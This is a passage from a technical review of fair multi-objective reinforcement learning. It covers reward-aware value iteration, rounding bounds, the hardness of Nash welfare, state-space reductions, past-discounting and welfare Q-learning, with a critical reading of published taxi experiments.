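The factor γᵏ in front is positive and the same for every option, so it has no effect on which option is best. What remains depends on R and k only through Z = R/γᵏ, the running totals in today's units. The agent can therefore use (s, Z) as its state. Since R grows by γᵏ · r and k grows by 1, the update is

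Z′ = (Z + r)/γ

If U(s, Z) is the highest achievable average of W(Z + G), the matching recursion is U(s, Z) = max over a of γ · E[U(s′, Z′)].

In the Nash example with a last choice, totals of (1, 0) become Z = (2, 0) after one step and Z = (4, 0) after two, so the agent can distinguish the two situations without tracking the time step. But totals of (1, 0.5) after two steps and (0.5, 0.25) after three both give Z = (4, 2). With an infinite horizon, the same action is best in both cases if the environment state is the same.

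Z can become very large. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received at the start counts as about 194 after 50 steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each person's future rewards can add up to at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10 in the same units. Under max-min or Gini welfare, once the gaps between people in Z exceed 10, their order can no longer change. From then on, W is a weighted sum with fixed weights, and the agent can ignore Z.

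The same replacement works for the unsmoothed sum of logarithms. That sum does not scale in this way, but dividing everyone's return by γᵏ only adds a constant to it. With smoothing, the replacement works if the designer starts every running total at λ instead of 0 and takes plain logarithms at the end. With a finite horizon, it saves nothing, because the agent needs t anyway and can compute k from t.

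### When the agent can leave out the totals

If W is a weighted sum, the scalar reward at each step, W(R + r) − W(R), equals W(r). As Kim and colleagues note, it then doesn't depend on the accumulated totals R. The agent also doesn't need the totals added to its state if the environment's state already records what each person has received, as a delivery system's log might.

More generally, if the best augmented policy always has the same totals whenever it reaches a given s with a given t, then a policy that uses only s and t can copy it exactly. Vamplew and Foale make a stronger claim, that the state s alone is enough, when they remark that fully deterministic environments are exempt. The three-step taxi of Peng and colleagues is a counterexample to that claim.

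The taxi's best plan was to give a ride in A, drive to B, and give a ride there. It therefore chooses an action in A twice. It should give a ride when the totals are (0, 0) and three steps are left, then drive to B when the totals are (1, 0) and two steps are left, because another ride in A would leave too little time for one in B.

Nothing here is random, yet the same state can occur with two different sets of totals, each with a different best action. The remark does hold within any single run of a policy that never randomises, sees only the state and eventually finishes the episode. Such a policy cannot visit a state twice, because it would repeat the same actions and loop forever, so each state it visits has only one set of totals. But the best plan may have to visit a state twice, which no such policy can do. Changing the goal to a weighted sum doesn't help either. Peng and colleagues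 point out that under any choice of weights, either three rides in A or two in B will score higher than one in each.

The taxi agent can use a clock instead of the accumulated totals, as can an agent in any other deterministic environment with a fixed starting state. The best augmented policy doesn't need to randomise, so it produces the same run every time, and the agent can reproduce that run by choosing each action according to the time step. Some learning methods may still need the totals. Vamplew and Foale note that multi-objective versions of Q-learning, which estimate each person's future rewards separately, can use past rewards explicitly when choosing an action.

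The timetable works only if the starting state is fixed. Suppose the original two-round example began in one of two states with equal probability, one giving rewards of (4, 0) and the other (0, 4), and both led to the same second round. Every move and reward would now be deterministic. But an agent with only a clock would still enter round two without knowing who had received the first reward, and would average 2, while an agent that sees the totals would get 4.

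## Solving the problem when the environment is known

If the designer knows the environment's rewards and transition probabilities, a computer can work out the best policy from the recursion for V without any trial and error. For ordinary MDPs, the standard method is value iteration, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Peng and colleagues adapt it to augmented states and call the result reward-aware value iteration, or RAVI. (A companion algorithm, RAEE, first learns the environment.)

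The main difficulty is that treating every possible history separately would mean handling roughly |S|^T cases, where |S| is the number of environment states. Storing reward totals instead of histories reduces the number of cases, because many histories lead to the same totals. Discounting can still produce very many different totals, so RAVI rounds them to a grid.

### Filling the table

With a grid width of α, RAVI rounds each person's total down to the nearest multiple of α:

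f(R) = ⌊R/α⌋ · α

With α = 0.5, for example, totals of (1.9, 0.81) become (1.5, 0.5). Peng and colleagues scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so nobody's total can exceed T and the grid is finite.

RAVI then fills a table with one value and one action for every combination of state s, rounded totals R and steps left t.

1. For t = 0, it stores V(s, R, 0) = W(R) for every state and every set of totals on the grid.
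2. It moves on to t = 1, then t = 2, and so on up to T. For each t, it goes through every state and all grid totals up to about T − t, which is the most anyone can have received by then.
3. For each action, it adds the discounted reward γ^(T−t) · r to R and rounds the result down. It looks up the value of each possible next state with these new totals and t − 1 steps left, and averages those values by their probabilities.
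4. It stores the highest average as V(s, R, t), along with the action that produced it.

To run the policy, the agent starts with totals of zero and T steps left. At each step it looks up the stored action, takes it, adds the reward to its totals and rounds them in the same way.

In the three-step taxi example, with Nash welfare, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, one entry is for the taxi in B with one step left and totals of (1, 0). Two steps have passed, so a ride now adds 0.81 to the second person's total. The new totals, (1, 0.81), round down to (1, 0.5), which has a Nash welfare of √0.5, or about 0.71. Driving to A would leave the totals at (1, 0), with a welfare of 0, so RAVI stores 0.71 and "ride".

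Now take the entry for two steps left, with the taxi in A and the same totals. Driving takes the taxi to B without changing the totals, and the table already has a value of 0.71 for that case. Another ride in A would give (1.9, 0), rounded to (1.5, 0), but would leave too little time for a ride in B, so that ride is worth 0. RAVI therefore stores the value 0.71 and the action "drive". Nothing is random here, so each average covers a single next state. If driving had an even chance of reaching B and otherwise left the taxi in A, it would be worth ½ · 0.71 + ½ · 0, or about 0.35.

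The real Nash welfare of this plan is √0.81 = 0.9. The calculation gave 0.71 because rounding took 0.31 off the second person's total. The stored actions are still the best ones. RAVI picks the best actions as long as its values rank them correctly, and the ranking can stay correct despite fairly large errors in the values.

### Why rounding errors add up

Each update rounds totals that earlier updates have already rounded. Suppose someone receives 0.4 at every step, without discounting, and α is 0.5. Each reward raises the total from 0 to 0.4, which rounds back down to 0. After ten steps the rounded total is still 0, whereas rounding only once at the end would have given the correct total of 4.

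Each rounding takes less than α off a person's total, so after T steps the rounded total is less than Tα below the real one. The gaps for n people add up to less than nTα. The designer has to choose α so that a gap of this size has little effect on welfare.

This is possible if W is uniformly continuous. That means that for any error ε the designer will accept, there is a distance δ such that two sets of totals less than δ apart, summing the differences over people, have welfare less than ε apart. Peng and colleagues' theorem states that RAVI with

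α = δ/(T · n)

produces a policy whose expected welfare is within ε of the best possible.

With this α, the rounded and real totals always differ by less than δ, so in every episode the welfare of the rounded totals is within ε of the real welfare. RAVI finds the policy with the highest expected welfare according to the rounded totals. This expected welfare is at most ε below the best real expected welfare, since the policy that achieves the best was among the candidates. RAVI rounds down, so the chosen policy's real totals are at least as high as its rounded ones. If W never falls when someone's return rises, the policy's real expected welfare is therefore at least as high as the value in the table.

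Peng and colleagues prove the bound differently, by induction on the number of steps left. If one rounding loses at most some amount of welfare, t roundings lose at most t times that amount. To keep the total loss below ε, each rounding may lose only ε/T. They assume a grid T times finer achieves this, which is true if W changes at a bounded rate but not for every uniformly continuous W. Near zero, Nash welfare for two people grows with the square root of the poorer person's total, so reducing the loss from a rounding by a factor of T requires a grid T² times finer. Their lemma also bounds only the value in the table, not the welfare the policy achieves. Comparing the totals directly, as above, avoids both problems, so the theorem holds for any W that never falls when someone gains.

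The required grid spacing depends on W. For max-min welfare, and for Gini welfare with weights that sum to 1, welfare never changes by more than the totals do, so δ can equal ε. The same is true of the sum of ln(x + 1), though Peng and colleagues use the smaller ε/n. Nash welfare needs a finer grid. If one of two people has 100 and the other has nothing, giving the second person h raises Nash welfare from 0 to 10√h, so h must be below 0.01 to keep the change below 1. The theorem doesn't cover the unsmoothed sum of logarithms because it is not uniformly continuous.

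Fan and colleagues had noted that finding the exact maximum of Nash welfare is intractable, and left open how closely an algorithm could provably approach it. RAVI partly answers this question by guaranteeing an absolute error of at most ε, but this guarantee is of little use if the best achievable welfare is itself smaller than ε.

### Running time

Peng and colleagues give the running time as proportional to

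|S|² · |A| · (T/α)^n

where |A| is the number of actions. For each set of totals, RAVI goes through |S| states, |A| actions and up to |S| next states, and there are about (T/α)^n sets of totals.

The published figure leaves out the loop over t. RAVI repeats the work for every number of steps left, although the grid is smaller when more steps remain. The sum of ((T − t)/α)^n over all t is about T/(n + 1) times (T/α)^n, so the published figure is too low by a factor of about T/(n + 1). With T = 100 and α = 1, the factor is about 34 for two people and 17 for five. The theorem's running time, |S|² · |A| · (nT²/δ)^n, needs the same correction. Peng and colleagues' main claim still holds, because the corrected time grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon, and exponentially only with the number of people.

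The updates for a given t depend only on the values for t − 1, so a computer can do them all at once. Peng and colleagues report that RAVI ran about 560 times faster on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor than on a 16-core desktop processor. But with T = 100 and α = 1, each additional person multiplies the work by nearly 100, so this speed-up offsets the added work of only one more person.

### The taxi experiments

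Peng and colleagues tested RAVI in a larger taxi environment that Fan and colleagues had used. The taxi moves around a 15×15 grid and carries one passenger at a time. Passengers wait in two to five queues, each with its own pickup and drop-off points, and each queue counts as one person. An episode lasts 100 steps, with no discounting, and α is 1. Peng and colleagues ran every method from ten random initialisations.

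They compared RAVI with four other methods. The first uses Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much future reward each action will bring. It makes a separate estimate for each queue, then picks the action whose estimates have the highest equally weighted sum. The second, a "mixture", uses Q-learning to learn one policy per queue and follows each for an equal share of the 100 steps. The third is also a mixture, but it calculates its policies from the known environment. The fourth is Fan and colleagues' welfare Q-learning, which takes past rewards into account when choosing an action.

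Besides Nash and max-min welfare, the experiments use p-welfare, the generalised mean ((1/n) · Σ Rᵢ^p)^(1/p). It equals the plain average at p = 1 and approaches Nash welfare as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. For Nash welfare, Peng and colleagues used RAVI to maximise the sum of logarithms with a smoothing constant of 10⁻⁸, then measured ordinary Nash welfare. This environment is deterministic, so the substitution shouldn't change which policy is best.

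The table gives each method's average score over the ten runs.

| People | Measure | RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Learned mixture | Calculated mixture | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nash | 7.56 | 5.34 | 5.14 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 2 | Max-min | 3.00 | 0.39 | 3.48 | 4.07 | 0 |
| 2 | p = −10 | 5.28 | 2.44 | 3.62 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 2 | p = 0.001 | 7.40 | 4.98 | 5.36 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 2 | p = 0.9 | 9.63 | 8.00 | 5.95 | 7.05 | 7.83 |
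| 3 | Nash | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.25 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 3 | Max-min | 2.00 | 0.09 | 2.03 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 3 | p = −10 | 3.12 | 2.56 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0 |
| 3 | p = 0.001 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 3.12 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 3 | p = 0.9 | 6.25 | 4.83 | 3.88 | 4.08 | 5.19 |
| 4 | Nash | 2.19 | 1.60 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 4 | Max-min | 1.70 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 4 | p = −10 | 1.03 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 4 | p = 0.001 | 2.15 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 1.13 | 0 |
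| 4 | p = 0.9 | 3.37 | 2.52 | 1.23 | 1.69 | 2.55 |
| 5 | Nash | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Max-min | 1.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | p = −10 | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | p = 0.001 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 5 | p = 0.9 | 3.29 | 2.88 | 1.22 | 1.76 | 2.84 |

RAVI has the highest score in 17 of the 20 rows. The weighted sum scores 0 except at p = 0.9, where the objective is close to the plain average and so barely penalises the taxi for ignoring a queue. The mixtures do fairly well with two queues, when each queue gets 50 steps, but with five queues each gets only 20. Peng and colleagues attribute the mixtures' zeros to this fixed division of time. They also write that RAVI's advantage becomes clearer with more people. The Nash scores fit this claim, as RAVI's lead over the next-best method grows from 18% with two people to 95% with five. At p = 0.9, however, the lead is 20%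 with two people and 14% with five.

RAVI has an advantage over the three methods that have to learn from experience, because it knows the environment in advance. Peng and colleagues tuned those three and let them converge before measuring them, but the closest comparison is still the calculated mixture, which also knows the environment in advance.

The experiments test whether RAVI finds a good sequence of actions. They don't test whether the agent needs to track each person's accumulated reward while it drives, because in this deterministic environment a sequence fixed in advance would work as well. Peng and colleagues leave random environments to future work.

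### Scores below the optimum

RAVI loses several of these comparisons, though it should lose none. With two people, it scores 3.00 on max-min welfare in every run, while the calculated mixture averages 4.07 and the learned mixture 3.48. With three people, it is slightly behind the learned mixture on max-min welfare (2.00 against 2.03) and behind the calculated mixture at p = 0.001 (3.31 against 3.46). These losses are unexpected because, if each delivery gives a whole-number reward, rounding with α = 1 changes nothing and RAVI should find the exact optimum. Peng and colleagues' remark that 1 is the smallest possible α suggests that the rewards are whole numbers.

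RAVI's other scores confirm that these are not optimal. At p = −10 with two people, it scores 5.279 in every run, which is the score for totals of 5 and 6. The same policy would have scored 5 on max-min welfare instead of 3, because the worse-off person gets 5. At p = 0.001 with three people, RAVI's Nash policy would have done better, because it scores 5.00 on Nash welfare, and p-welfare with a positive p is never lower than Nash welfare.

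The same check reveals problems in rows where RAVI scores highest. With four and five people, RAVI scores just over 1 at p = −10. But its max-min policies give the worst-off person 1.7 on average, and p-welfare is never lower than the minimum, so those policies would have scored at least 1.7 at p = −10.

The published paper doesn't explain these results. One possible cause is that the program's table covered too few totals. With five people, 100 steps and α = 1, the full grid has 101⁵, or about 10.5 billion, sets of totals for each environment state, far too many for one graphics processor to store. The program must therefore have used a smaller range, and if that range left out totals the taxi could reach, its scores would be lower. A programming error could also be the cause. Neither problem would affect the theorem, but RAVI's reported scores are best read as lower bounds on the best achievable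 scores.

### Coarser grids

Peng and colleagues also ran the taxi experiments with α set to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. At 1.5, Nash welfare fell slightly, from 7.56 to 7.08 with two people and from 2.31 to 2.03 with five, while max-min welfare fell to 1 for every number of people. At 2 or more, every score was 0, which they attribute to how rarely the taxi earns a reward.

The rounding rule gives a more direct explanation for the zeros. If a delivery pays 1 and α is 2, each delivery rounds down to 0, so the totals in the table stay at 0 and every policy looks equally bad. But the same should happen at α = 1.5, where Nash welfare hardly fell. Rounding to the nearest grid point would fit the results better. A delivery would then count as 1.5 when α is 1.5, and as 0 when α is 2.5 or 3. At α = 2 it falls halfway between two grid points, and many programs round such ties to the even multiple, here 0.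 The experiments may therefore have used a different rounding rule from the one in the paper.

In a separate test with γ = 0.999, Peng and colleagues varied α between 0.4 and 1.2. They report that RAVI often still beat the other methods, although the theorem would require an α of 0.0025 for an error of 1. A finer grid did not always give a better policy. They suggest that the grid's alignment with the smoothness of W matters. Its alignment with the size of the rewards probably matters too, since a reward just below a multiple of α loses almost a whole grid step when RAVI rounds it down.

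### Resources and damage

The second test environment, Scavenger, has two objectives rather than two people. In 20 steps on a 15×15 grid, the agent collects up to six resources and tries to avoid enemies, which occupy a third of the cells. One measure is the number of resources minus the cube of any excess damage above 2. RAVI averages 3.40 on this measure, compared with 1.44 for the next-best method, welfare Q-learning. The other measure is R^0.4 · (1/(D + 1))^0.6, where R here is the number of resources and D is the damage. RAVI scores 1.34, and the weighted sum is second with 0.87.

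The environment's state already shows which resources the agent has collected, so the running totals add only the damage so far. This can change the best action under the first measure, because an agent with no damage can pass an enemy without penalty, while for one that has used up its allowance of 2, each further unit of damage adds a larger penalty than the last.

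## Estimating and reducing the size of the state space

A designer can estimate the size of RAVI's table in advance by counting the sets of totals it must cover in each environment state and at each time step. This count often determines whether a table is practical.

### Counting the totals

Suppose an episode has T = 100 steps, there is no discounting, and each person receives a reward of 0 or 1 at every step. Each person's total is then a whole number from 0 to 100, so the full grid for n people has 101ⁿ combinations of totals, which is 10,201 for two people and about 10.5 billion for five.

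Many of these sets of totals may be impossible to reach. If only one person can receive a reward at each step, the n totals add up to at most 100. Each possible set corresponds to one way of dividing 100 steps among n + 1 recipients, where the extra recipient stands for steps that reward nobody. The number of ways is the binomial coefficient C(T + n, n), which for T = 100 is 5,151 for two people and about 96.6 million for five.

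Rewards often come less than once per step. If an episode can contain at most ten, 10 replaces T in the formula, and five people have C(15, 5) = 3,003 possible sets of totals. Rewards are also infrequent in the taxi environment that Peng and colleagues used, because each delivery takes several steps. With five queues, RAVI scored 3.29 at p = 0.9. This score can't exceed the average reward per queue, so if each delivery earns a reward of 1, the taxi made about 16 or more deliveries per episode. If it could never make more than 20, a table would need to cover 53,130 sets of totals per environment state and time step, rather than 10.5 billion.

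The designer can use ordinary value iteration to find the largest possible number of deliveries, by giving a reward of 1 for every delivery, whoever it is for. In a random environment, the calculation should use the best possible next state instead of the average over next states, because the table must also cover lucky episodes.

With discounting, far more totals are possible. At γ = 0.9, no two different sequences of zeros and ones give the same total. If two did, their difference would be a polynomial with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 that equals zero at 9/10. By the rational root theorem, 9 would then divide one of the nonzero coefficients, which is impossible. Without rounding, one person can therefore have 2¹⁰⁰ different totals, or about 10³⁰.

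### How the welfare function sets the grid width

RAVI's guarantee uses a grid width of α = δ/(Tn), where δ is how far people's totals can move, added together, before welfare changes by ε. Each person's total can then take about T/α values.

The grid can be coarser for max-min and Gini welfare, where δ = ε. These measures change by no more than the largest change in any one person's total, so α = ε/T is enough. With T = 100 and an allowed error of 1, α is 0.01 and each total can take about 10,000 values.

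Nash welfare, which is steep near zero, needs a grid that gets much finer as the number of people grows. Suppose one person has nothing and the other n − 1 have T each. Giving the first person a small amount h raises Nash welfare from 0 to (h · T^(n−1))^(1/n). To keep this below ε, h must be below

δ = εⁿ / T^(n−1)

No other case needs a smaller δ than the example does. If the sizes of the changes in people's totals add up to h, the product of the totals changes by at most h · T^(n−1), because each person's change is multiplied by the other n − 1 totals, none of which exceeds T. The nth root of the product then changes by at most the nth root of that amount, which is how much it changes in the example.

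The table below uses RAVI's general formula for α, with T = 100 and ε = 1.

| People | Measure | δ | α | Values per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Max-min or Gini | 1 | 0.005 | 20,000 |
| 2 | Nash | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 2 million |
| 5 | Max-min or Gini | 1 | 0.002 | 50,000 |
| 5 | Nash | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 trillion |

Even for max-min welfare, five people would need 50,000⁵ sets of totals, or about 3 × 10²³. These grid widths protect against the worst case, in which every rounding loses almost a whole grid step. If there is no discounting and every reward is a multiple of some unit, a grid with that spacing records the totals exactly, for any W.

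Nash welfare allows a larger δ when people's totals stay away from zero. With two people and T = 100, δ can be 0.2 instead of 0.01 if neither person's rounded or real total ends below 1. Smoothing with a constant λ helps only if λ is fairly large. The sum of ln(Rᵢ + λ) changes at a rate of up to 1/λ, so δ = λε. This gives δ = ε at λ = 1, but δ = 10⁻⁸ε at the λ = 10⁻⁸ that Peng and colleagues used in the taxi experiments.

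### Why many people make the problem hard

Fan and colleagues' hardness theorem implies that a better algorithm can't, in general, remove RAVI's difficulty with large numbers of people. No polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare for every number of people unless P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

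The theorem relies on a reduction from the problem of dividing indivisible goods, where each item must go whole to one person and people may value it differently. In the reinforcement learning version, each step of an episode assigns one item. The state identifies the next item, the action is the choice of who gets it, and that person's reward is the value they place on it. Each person's final total is the value of all the items they received, so an algorithm that finds the best policy also finds the best division.

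This small environment has no randomness, and each state occurs only once per episode, so some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. Finding that policy is hard, and giving the agent more memory doesn't make it easier.

Lee (2015) proved in *APX-Hardness of Maximizing Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items* that the division problem is APX-hard. According to *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* (2024), APX-hard problems have no polynomial-time approximation scheme unless P = NP. Such a scheme could get within any chosen percentage of the optimum.

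Lee starts from a graph with N vertices, each with three edges. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a cover of about 0.5103N vertices from graphs in which every cover has at least about 0.5155N. Lee creates one person for each vertex and one for each edge, and three kinds of item:

- 0.5103N items worth 1 to any vertex's person and nothing to the others.
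- One item per edge, worth 0.6 to that edge's person only.
- One item for each end of each edge, worth 1/3 to the person for that vertex and 0.4 to the person for that edge.

If the small cover exists, everyone can get at least 1. Each vertex in the cover gets an item worth 1, and every other vertex gets its three items worth 1/3 each. Each edge has an end in the cover, so a 0.4 item is free to add to the edge's own 0.6. If every cover has at least 0.5155N vertices, no division gives everyone 1. Lee shows that the best Nash welfare is then lower by a fixed factor, about 1.00008 for the best choice of item values.

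That factor is tiny, but the same construction gives a much larger one for max-min welfare. If the graph has no small enough cover, the person for some vertex gets at most 2/3 or the person for some edge gets only 0.6. An algorithm that always came within a factor of less than 1.5 of the best max-min welfare could therefore distinguish graphs that have a small enough cover from graphs that don't.

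Having only a few sizes of reward doesn't always make the problem easier. *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare in 2-Value Instances* (Akrami, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2021) studies division problems in which every value is one of two whole numbers. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for cases where the smaller number divides the larger, but proves that the problem is APX-hard when the values are 4 and 5.

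This is consistent with RAVI's guarantee, because RAVI runs in polynomial time only for a fixed number of people. In Lee's construction, a graph with N vertices gives 2.5N people, so the number of people grows with the graph. A graph with 20 vertices already gives 50 people and about 100 items, and even a grid with α = 1 would have about 10¹⁰⁰ sets of totals. *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare under Two-Sided Preferences* (2023) cites approximation schemes for the division problem that likewise work for any fixed number of people.

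A fixed number of states can still be too large. With the δ derived for Nash welfare, RAVI's grid for n people grows as T^(n(n+1)), which is T⁶ for two people and T³⁰ for five.

### Keeping only the gaps

Under max-min welfare, and under Gini welfare with weights that sum to 1, adding the same constant to everyone's total doesn't change which action is best. The agent therefore needs to know only the gaps between people's totals.

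To use this, the agent subtracts the smallest total from everyone's total after each step, so that the worst-off person always stands at 0. It receives the subtracted amount as an immediate reward. If D is the vector of gaps and m is the smallest entry of D + r, the recursion without discounting is

U(s, D, 0) = W(D)

U(s, D, t) = max over a of E[m + U(s′, D + r − m, t − 1)]

where subtracting m means subtracting it from every entry. The grid shrinks from (T + 1)ⁿ sets to (T + 1)ⁿ − Tⁿ. For T = 100, that is 201 instead of 10,201 for two people, and about 510 million instead of 10.5 billion for five.

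With Nash welfare, the agent can't track only the gap between two people's totals. Suppose the last choice is between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 3). If the totals so far are (0, 2), the first option is better, with a Nash welfare of 1.4 against 0. If they are (10, 12), the gap is the same but the second option is better, at 12.2 against 11.5.

For max-min welfare, the agent can also ignore part of a large lead over the worst-off person. If each person can gain at most 1 per step and t steps remain, someone who is t or more ahead of the worst-off person can't finish below them, so the agent can record any lead above t as t. A lead also can't exceed the number of steps already taken, so with T = 100 no recorded lead exceeds 50. For Gini welfare, the agent can instead sort the people by total and cap the gap between each person and the next at t, because people on opposite sides of a gap that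 large can no longer change places.

### Interchangeable people

If people are interchangeable, the agent can sort their totals and ignore which total belongs to whom. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) gives exact conditions for this in a common type of problem, where each person has their own state, such as a patient's health, that changes independently of other people's states, and people are linked only by sharing limited resources. Everyone must have the same possible states and actions, transition probabilities and rewards. An action must use the same resources whoever it is for, and swapping people must not change the probabilities of the starting states.

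Nash, max-min and Gini welfare also stay the same when people swap returns. Under these conditions, swapping two people's states along with their totals doesn't change the best achievable welfare, so the table only has to include how many people have each combination of state and total. To act, the agent sorts the people, looks up the action for the sorted list and applies it to the person in each position.

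Tu and colleagues use the symmetry to prove a stronger result for the welfare of expected returns. Relabelling the people at random gives everyone the same expected return without changing the sum. A policy that maximises the plain sum and treats people alike therefore also maximises Gini welfare. The argument fails for expected welfare. In the two-round example, tossing a coin in round two maximises the sum and treats both people alike, but achieves only half the best expected max-min welfare.

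Sorting would be a mistake in the taxi environment, where some queues may be easier to serve than others. If people are interchangeable only within certain groups, the agent can sort within each group.

The next table compares the number of sets of totals for T = 100 and rewards of 0 or 1. The sorted rows assume that the environment's state contains nothing specific to any one person.

| Totals to record | Two people | Five people |
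|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 10,201 | 10.5 billion |
| At most one reward per step | 5,151 | 96.6 million |
| At most ten rewards per episode | 66 | 3,003 |
| Gaps only (max-min or Gini) | 201 | 510 million |
| Capped gaps (max-min) | 101 | 32.5 million |
| Sorted totals | 5,151 | 96.6 million |
| Sorted, capped gaps (max-min) | 51 | 316,251 |

The capped rows give the largest number needed at any time step. Sorting the full grid happens to leave the same number of sets as allowing one reward per step.

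### Discounting the past

All these reductions except rounding leave the best policy unchanged. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose one that changes the objective. Their agent gradually forgets old rewards by multiplying each person's total by a past-discount factor γₚ before adding the new reward:

Z_new = γₚ · Z_old + r

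Z is the ordinary running total of rewards when γₚ = 1 and only the latest reward when γₚ = 0. A reward's weight halves about every 7 steps when γₚ = 0.9 and about every 69 steps when γₚ = 0.99.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z can't exceed 1 + γₚ + γₚ² + … = 1/(1 − γₚ). A grid of width α therefore needs about 1/((1 − γₚ)α) values per person, however long the episode lasts, compared with about T/α for ordinary totals. With α = 1, γₚ = 0.99 and T = 10,000, that is 100 values instead of 10,000. At T = 100, both need about 100 values. The number of combinations of these values still grows exponentially with the number of people, so 100 values each for ten people gives 100¹⁰ combinations. Rounding errors shrink along with old rewards, so they add up to less than α/(1 − γₚ) per person instead of Tα.

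Ordinary discounting also keeps totals below 1/(1 − γ), but it shrinks later rewards instead of earlier ones. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after 500 steps adds less than 0.007 to a person's total, so rounding totals to a coarse grid would erase it.

Kumar and Yeoh argue that forgetting past rewards can be fairer than keeping full totals. In their example, Alice collects rewards alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. An agent with full totals may then favour Bob until he catches up, which penalises Alice for rewards she received when nobody else was there. Kumar and Yeoh also say that full totals are especially relevant in areas such as long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting past disparities matters.

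Forgetting can also let an agent be unfair early on. Suppose it gives one unit per step to one of two people for 100 steps, with γₚ = 0.9, and its score is the smaller final Z. If it alternates throughout, each person receives 50 units and it scores 4.74. If it gives the first person everything for 50 steps and then alternates, they receive 75 and 25 units, but it scores slightly higher, at 4.76. Rewarding the agent for each change in W(Z), without discounting those rewards, leads to the same preference.

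In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, the agent allocates two indivisible resources among ten people at each step. Each person who gets a resource receives a reward equal to their need at that moment, which is drawn at random between 0 and 1, or between 0.8 and 1 for two advantaged people. Kumar and Yeoh trained agents with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for 1 million steps in each of ten runs. The agent's reward at each step was 0.1 times the total reward plus 0.9 times the change in W(Z), where W was either max-min welfare or the smoothed sum of logarithms.

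An agent that tracked full totals learned fair policies for episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents that discounted past rewards remained fair in long episodes. A γₚ of 0.9 was enough for the sum of logarithms, while max-min welfare needed 0.99. Kumar and Yeoh measured inequality on the undiscounted totals, so the improvement wasn't just a result of changing the measure. However, discounting works well in this setting because the same people are present throughout and their needs follow the same pattern, so an agent that keeps every recent stretch fair also keeps the whole episode fair.

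Kumar and Yeoh attribute the failure of full totals to the unbounded state space, but their experiments don't isolate that cause. PPO's neural network doesn't store a separate entry for each state, so the grid count doesn't directly determine how hard the problem is to learn. Also, 1 million steps is only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps each, and they note that some of the weaker agents seemed to be catching up when training ended.

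With the sum of logarithms, the agent's reward for fairness also shrinks as totals grow, while its reward for increasing the overall total stays the same size. Giving 0.5 to someone with a total of 1 raises the sum of logarithms by about 0.41, but giving 0.5 to someone with 1,000 raises the sum by only 0.0005. The agent with full totals therefore had less reason to be fair later in a long episode, however well it could learn. This doesn't explain the failure under max-min welfare, where raising the minimum by 0.5 always earns the same reward. Giving the agent the gaps instead of the totals might have helped under max-min welfare without changing the objective, but Kumar and Yeoh didn't test this.

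## Learning with tables: welfare Q-learning

RAVI works only if the designer knows the environment's probabilities, and its table has to cover every set of running totals. With Welfare Q-learning, which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2023, the agent learns from experience instead. It uses the running totals to choose actions but leaves them out of its table. This keeps the table small but makes some forecasts wrong. Fan and colleagues also claim to prove that the table's values converge as the agent learns, but their proof contains an error.

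### The algorithm line by line

In ordinary Q-learning, the table holds one number, Q(s, a), for each state and action. It estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. Welfare Q-learning replaces that number with a vector containing one estimate for each of the n people, so the table holds |S| · |A| · n numbers. The designer sets a discount factor γ and a learning rate β, which controls how much each new experience changes an estimate.

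1. Before training, the agent fills the table with starting values, such as zeros.
2. At the start of each episode, it sets the running totals R to zero and the step count k to 0.
3. In state s, it usually takes the action with the highest W(R + γᵏ · Q(s, a)). Now and then it takes a random action instead, so that it keeps trying everything.
4. It receives a reward vector r and reaches a new state s′.
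5. It finds the action a* with the highest W(Q(s′, a*)), leaving R out.
6. It moves the old forecast part of the way towards a new one: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β · [r + γ · Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)].
7. It adds γᵏ · r to R, adds 1 to k, and returns to step 3 until the episode ends.

The agent uses the totals to choose an action in step 3, but not to learn in steps 5 and 6. Suppose there is no discounting, β is 0.1 and W is Nash welfare. The agent has totals of (0, 5) when it takes an action with a forecast of (2, 2). It receives (1, 0) and reaches a state with two actions, whose forecasts are (3, 0) and (1, 1). The Nash welfare of these forecasts is 0 and 1, so the agent selects the second in step 5. The new estimate is (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1), and the stored forecast moves from (2, 2) to (2, 1.9).

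The totals are now (1, 5). The first action would bring them to (4, 5), with a Nash welfare of about 4.5, and the second to (2, 6), with about 3.5. The agent therefore takes the first action, although the forecast it has just updated assumed the second. The forecasts in the table would be right only if the agent ignored what people had already received when choosing later actions.

### When the forecasts are good enough

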